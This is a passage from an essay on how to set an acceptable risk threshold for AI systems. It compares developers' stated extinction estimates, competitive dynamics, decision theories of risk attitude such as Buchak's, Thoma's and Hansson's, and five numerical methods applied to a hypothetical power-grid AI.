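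They conclude that probability estimates should inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but shouldn't determine either until the estimates improve. That seems right for a decision about a particular model. Poor estimates are a weaker reason for keeping the risk limit secret or undefined, because a company can say what risk it would accept even if it can't yet measure the risk it is taking.

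### What companies' conduct shows

When developers decline to state a limit, their conduct still looks like a revealed preference about how much risk is acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that industry leaders give figures of this size while their companies continue developing AI.

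Taken literally, the figures stated for frontier AI imply accepting a risk of at least 1 in 10. That is far above any limit for reactors or aircraft, and in economic models it is justified only if the benefits are enormous. But the figures mix human extinction with other very bad outcomes, and companies do not base their decisions on an employee's estimate. The figures also describe the total risk from AI, whereas a company that continues accepts only the extra risk it adds. Someone who expects rivals to build the same technology may believe that this extra risk is close to zero or even negative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has explained his own participation this way.

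Companies sometimes delay a release over concerns about harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI never gave a probability of harm that would have stopped the release altogether.

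Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it then. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude's public release followed in 2023. The delay shows that Anthropic thought the safety improvement was worth what it gave up by waiting, but inferring a tolerance for risk requires knowing both what it gave up and how much risk the delay removed.

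Competition makes all of this conduct hard to interpret. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to continue, and each one that does so adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which would cost each company 100 units. A company that continues alone gains 10 units, and its rival loses 5 by falling behind. If both continue, each gains 3. After subtracting the expected cost of catastrophe, one company's results are:

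| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 0 | −10 |
| **Company continues** | 5 | −7 |

Each company is better off continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue, and each ends up with −7 when both could have had 0. An observer who saw two companies running a 10% risk would conclude that they find it acceptable, even though each would prefer that both stopped. Similarly, a company that delays alone falls behind and gains little safety while its rivals carry on, so it may wait a much shorter time than it would choose to if everyone had to wait.

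Conduct can also mislead in the other direction. Even without rivals, a company might accept a risk that the public would refuse, because the company and its investors receive much of the profit, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no stake in the company. Anyone who wants to keep building frontier AI also has a motive to believe that someone else would build it anyway.

Support for a binding limit would be better evidence, because such a limit would hold back rivals too. A company that considers a 10% risk unacceptable but would fall behind if it stopped alone has good reason to support a limit well below 10% for everyone. If it opposes every such limit, competition is a weaker explanation for its conduct.

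## Whose tolerance counts, and how to turn the evidence into a number

A binding limit on AI risk has to start from somebody's tolerance, whether that of the people who use a system, the company that builds it, or everyone it could harm. Surveys and accident records can show how much their tolerances differ, but choosing whose to use is a moral decision.

### Copying the user or setting a standard

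*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to give an AI an attitude to risk. A proxy learns and copies its user's attitude, as a personal assistant learns how early her boss likes to reach the airport. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude chosen by its developer, and users choose among several such tools.

Which is better depends partly on why people's attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client is cautious only because she thinks caution will make her better off, she has lost nothing. But if she objects to the gamble itself, the adviser has deprived her of something even though she is richer, and only a proxy would respect her objection.

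A client who cares only about the money may do better with a tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The conservative portfolio lost up to 14% along the way, and the aggressive one up to 44%. An AI that copied a saver's dislike of short-term losses could leave her with less than half of what the aggressive portfolio would have earned her.

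Copying people's risk tolerance also requires measuring it. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's choices between hypothetical gambles vary with the method of asking and predict real behaviour poorly. Asking people how cautious they are in general gets more reliable answers, but these are coarse, and a designer can't tell from "fairly cautious" whether to set the threshold at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

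One compromise is an AI that copies its user's attitude to risk, but only within limits set by the developer. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend such limits because a reckless user could otherwise endanger other people through the AI. They mention a power grid as an extreme case, where the AI's choices affect millions. The user of a grid AI is the utility, so an AI that copied its user exactly would apply one company's attitude to risk to all 10 million residents.

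### One decision or thousands

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks on whose behalf an AI takes a risk, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car could act for its owner, who would otherwise have made the decision at the wheel. It could also act for the designer or regulator who controls thousands of such cars at once. Her examples show that how the car should behave can depend on which of them it acts for.

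In one of them, a rescue centre can send its only team to either of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

Now suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in advance. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious choice looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

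The same happens when a car must choose between endangering one person and endangering two. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing someone stumbling at the roadside. If it moves over, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Across 100,000 such moments, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and moving over about 200, yet many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people at once.

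Thoma finds serious problems with both designs. If cars copy cautious drivers, they will almost certainly kill more people in total. Cars that minimise total deaths will sometimes do things their owners would never have done, and the owners have to live with the memory. This design also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

Her argument for ignoring individual caution requires many decisions with independent results, and the number needed depends on the odds. If the rescue team had only a 34% chance of saving the group of three, gambling would still save slightly more people on average, but it would take about 27,000 accidents before the designer could be 99% sure that gambling would save more people in total.

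Losses from catastrophes may never average out. A hundred grids that share a flaw can fail together, so they are closer to one gamble than to a hundred. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that some events, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to balance out. This removes one argument for treating catastrophic risks neutrally, but doesn't show how much extra caution they deserve.

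### Caution on behalf of strangers

A developer rarely knows how much risk each affected person would accept. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that anyone choosing for a stranger should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk.

Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People may reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice, even if you learn that most people would risk the heat, as long as a sizeable minority would refuse. Tastes are different, because if most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a good enough reason to buy it for someone.

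Buchak's theory can be turned into a number for the grid AI. It values a gamble with two possible outcomes as

worst outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(x) is below x, so improvements that might not happen count for less.

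As before, the AI saves B, or $1 billion a year, and a disaster costs L, or $10 billion. The better outcome is B and the worst is B − L, so the AI may run if

r(1 − p) > 1 − B/L = 0.9

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports that Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near the point where the worse half of outcomes counts five times as much as the better half. The better half then gets a weight of 1/6, so r(½) = 1/6. One simple curve that fits is r(x) = x^2.585, which gives a highest acceptable risk of about 1 in 25 a year, compared with 1 in 10 under expected utility.

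Even caution close to the most Buchak considers reasonable makes the rule only about 2.5 times stricter. A curve that gave more weight to rare disasters would lower the risk limit further. But the $10 million value of a life comes from choices people made under risk, so it may already include some of their caution, and adding Buchak's function could count that caution twice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that her principle gives too little weight to lost opportunities. A client whose adviser was too timid has lost the chance of a higher income, and so has grounds for complaint too. Residents who never get cheaper electricity could make the same complaint.

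The principle becomes harder to apply when a choice affects many people. Mogensen describes two lotteries for two people. The combined winnings are the same whichever ticket comes up, but both people prefer the second lottery. A planner who applies caution to the combined winnings would be indifferent between them. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's approach can even recommend an option that everyone affected would reject.

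Mogensen discusses Richard Pettigrew's argument that humanity's survival is a gamble, since the future could go terribly. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing and gives enough weight to the worst outcomes might therefore prefer humanity to die out. Pettigrew sees this as grounds for distrusting that way of reasoning. Mogensen replies that the principle of respecting people's attitudes to risk applies to each person's own prospects. If someone will exist only under some outcomes, it makes no sense to ask which gamble is better for that person, so the principle can't guide choices that determine who will be born.

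### Benefits to some and risks to others

Adding up costs and benefits allows a large enough gain for some people to outweigh any risk to others. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose profits benefit a whole country while its neighbours bear all the health risk. In a starker case, a chemical plant has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix, and he would have a 90% chance of dying. The plant could instead release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas causes ten, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to put almost the whole risk on one man.

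He then looks for a principle that would protect people in the repairman's position. An absolute right not to be endangered fails for the same reason as Huemer's absolute bans, because it would forbid even driving. The right could lapse below some probability of harm, but the idea of a right doesn't determine what that probability is. Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto someone else's driving or heating a house with coal, so people could do very little. Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions doesn't help either, because philosophers disagree about which rule for handling risk those people would use.

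Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Hansson's proposal that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly all of them gain from being able to drive.

The grid AI could fail this test even when it passes the cost-benefit calculation. Suppose all 1,000 deaths in a blackout would be among 10,000 residents who depend on electric medical equipment. At the break-even risk of 1 in 10 a year, each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year, in return for the same $100 saving as everyone else. The total number of deaths is the same, so the result of the cost-benefit calculation doesn't change. Spending 1% of the savings on backup batteries would provide $1,000 a year for each person in the group, and might make the arrangement fair.

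Some regulators already make allowances of this kind. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. But Hansson's test doesn't give a probability, and people can disagree about what counts as fair. The test is also hard to apply to frontier AI, where a catastrophe could kill people who never used the system or gained anything from it. Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Ethical risk for AI* that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI's design can be wronged if that person neglects their responsibilities.

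### Dread as a value or an error

Surveys show that people dread some kinds of death much more than others, and a designer has to decide whether the AI should give those deaths more weight. Slovic argued that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns, such as fairness and control, that experts leave out when they count deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reviewed Slovic's collected work in 2002, agrees that people care about more than the number of deaths, but thinks factual mistakes explain much of their fear. When an outcome is frightening enough, people tend to ignore how unlikely it is. Sunstein wants governments to act on the public's values but not on its factual mistakes.

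The evidence supports both. Many of the people who feared nuclear power in the 1970s expected far more deaths than the official studies predicted, which is a disagreement about facts. But when Chilton and colleagues told people how common each kind of accident was, they still dreaded train crashes more than car crashes.

A designer can't tell from a survey answer alone which of these it reflects. Suppose residents say that preventing a death in a blackout is worth twice as much as preventing one on the road. If they say so because they would be trapped and helpless, the designer should arguably double the AI's penalty weight for blackout deaths. If they say so because they think blackouts are twice as likely as they really are, doubling the weight would build their mistake into the objective. And if they suspect that the engineers don't understand the system, the designer should raise the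 estimated probability of failure but not the penalty weight, because raising both would count the same worry twice.

Researchers could separate these reasons by telling people the odds, checking that they believe them, and then asking again. Any premium that remained would be better evidence of a value. As Sunstein accepts, even mistaken fear does some harm, because people who lie awake worrying about a blackout are worse off even if it never comes. Explaining the odds may relieve that fear more cheaply than redesigning the AI.

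### Accepting options, not risks

The discussion so far treats acceptable risk as a property of the AI. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for American nuclear regulators, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option, which also has a cost and some benefits. They accept the option because it seems better than the alternatives.

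Suppose the grid AI has a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing the disaster, while the human operators it would replace have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Choosing the AI makes sense even for someone who considers 1 in 5,000 far too high. Then engineers find a manual backup that costs $1 million a year and cuts the AI's risk to 1 in 50,000. The backup prevents 0.18 expected deaths a year, worth $1.8 million at $10 million per death prevented, so running the AI without it is no longer acceptable, even though the risk of the original design hasn't changed.

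On this view, no single probability is acceptable for every AI, and a limit borrowed from another industry is suspect because that industry chose among different options. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, adds that any decision about whether a risk is acceptable should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed to it.

Whoever draws up the list of options can control the result. A company could make a dangerous AI look acceptable by comparing it only with a worse one. A fixed limit is cruder, but it doesn't depend on anyone listing the options honestly.

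### One power grid under five methods

The evidence gives the following limits for the grid AI. The last column shows the value per death at which a cost-benefit calculation would reach the same limit.

| Method | Highest yearly chance of the disaster | If the savings doubled | Equivalent value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | $10 million |
| The same VSL, doubled for dread | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | $20 million |
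| Five times safer than human operators | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $5 billion |
| British 50-death criterion, extended to 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion |
| Former Dutch limit | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | $1,000 trillion |

The third row assumes that human operators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster each year, a figure nobody has measured. The fourth row assumes that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. A designer would still need to convert whichever limit they chose into limits on the AI's individual actions.

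The highest limit is 100 million times the lowest. Most of that gap arises because the first two methods put a price on risk, and so permit more of it as the benefit grows, while the British and Dutch limits stay fixed however large the benefit is. It has nothing to do with how much people value their lives. The ratio of five also ignores the savings, but the limit it produces depends on how safe human operators are. If they had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the disaster, the AI's limit would be 1 in 500,000, which is stricter than the British criterion.

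A price can also set a stricter limit than a ceiling does. With a VSL of $10 million, an AI that saved $50,000 a year could run a risk of at most 1 in 200,000, half what the British criterion allows. The two methods give the same limit when the savings are $100,000 a year. The grid AI saves 10,000 times that, so the price allows it 10,000 times the risk that the British criterion does.

This also explains the absurd figures in the last column. The Dutch government set its limit for installations such as filling stations, where the benefits were much smaller and a safer layout or a different site was often available. Dividing the grid's savings by that limit gives a price of $1,000 trillion per life, several times what the whole world produces in a year, but the government never decided that a life was worth that much.

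### Ways to combine the methods

One way to turn the evidence into numbers is to copy HSE, which sets a ceiling on risk and uses cost-benefit analysis below it. The AI would get a fixed limit on the risk of catastrophe and a penalty weight for all harm.

The ceiling would provide nearly all the protection against the grid disaster. At a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the AI causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, valued at $100,000. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify spending at most $100,000 a year on further precautions, or $1 million if the operator had to spend up to ten times the benefit. The penalty weight would matter more for frequent small harms that the ceiling doesn't cover, such as injuries during local power cuts.

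This ceiling does not account for the alternatives. An AI with a 1 in 5,000 risk would be banned for exceeding 1 in 100,000, and the region would keep human operators who are five times as dangerous. The regulator could apply the same ceiling to the humans, but that would leave nobody to run the grid. It could instead make an exception for any system safer than the one it replaces. That is sensible if the regulator checks the comparison itself, but if companies make the comparison, the exception is open to the same abuse as marginal risk, where each developer excuses its own model by pointing to another developer's.

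Another approach is to apply every method and use the strictest result. This avoids deciding which method is right, and it fits Buchak's idea that a choice made for strangers should be one that no reasonable person could call too risky. For the grid, the threshold would be 1 in a billion.

But then a single outlier sets the limit, and the other four methods have no effect. Adding another method could only make the limit stricter, even if the evidence for that method were weak. Refusing the AI also gives up savings that could have prevented 100 deaths a year elsewhere. Although nobody will know who they were, the people who would have been saved have as strong a complaint as the victims of a blackout.

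A weighted mix would let every method count for something. With equal weights, however, the result depends on what the designer averages:

| What the designer averages | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| The five probabilities | 1 in 33 |
| The logarithms of the probabilities | 1 in 10,000 |
| The equivalent values per death | 1 in 200 million |

Averaging the probabilities lets the most lenient methods dominate, while averaging the values per death lets the Dutch limit dominate. Averaging logarithms treats each tenfold difference equally, which seems the fairest of these, but the result still depends on which methods the designer includes. Leaving out the Dutch limit, because it is no longer in force, raises the result from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 560. Leaving out the dread premium instead, because it is only a variation on the VSL, lowers it to about 1 in 47,000. Someone who wanted a particular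 answer could probably get it by choosing an average that looks reasonable.

The remaining possibility is to let the public decide, using the methods as evidence. A panel of residents could hear what each method implies and then choose between real options, such as the current operators, the AI, and the AI with a costly backup. This would follow Fischhoff and colleagues' advice to compare options, and it would involve the people exposed to the danger. It has some precedent, since Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators as an example of public consultation on risk limits. They also list questions that anyone setting such a limit has to answer, including how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should matter, and what to do when all the estimates are uncertain. A panel can decide these questions more legitimately than an engineer working alone.

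Discussion may not produce a stable answer, though. In a study by Beattie and colleagues, people who talked in groups before valuing safety still offered similar amounts for risk reductions of very different sizes. A panel also needs a voting rule. If a bare majority can accept the AI, it can impose a danger on residents who depend on medical equipment, and Buchak would say that other people's willingness is no reason to expose them. If the vote must be unanimous, one member can block everything, as Hansson warned. Organisers could at least test the procedure by giving several panels the same options in different words. If one panel settles on 1 in 1,000 and another on 1 in a million, the limit depends mostly on how the question was worded and who was on the panel.
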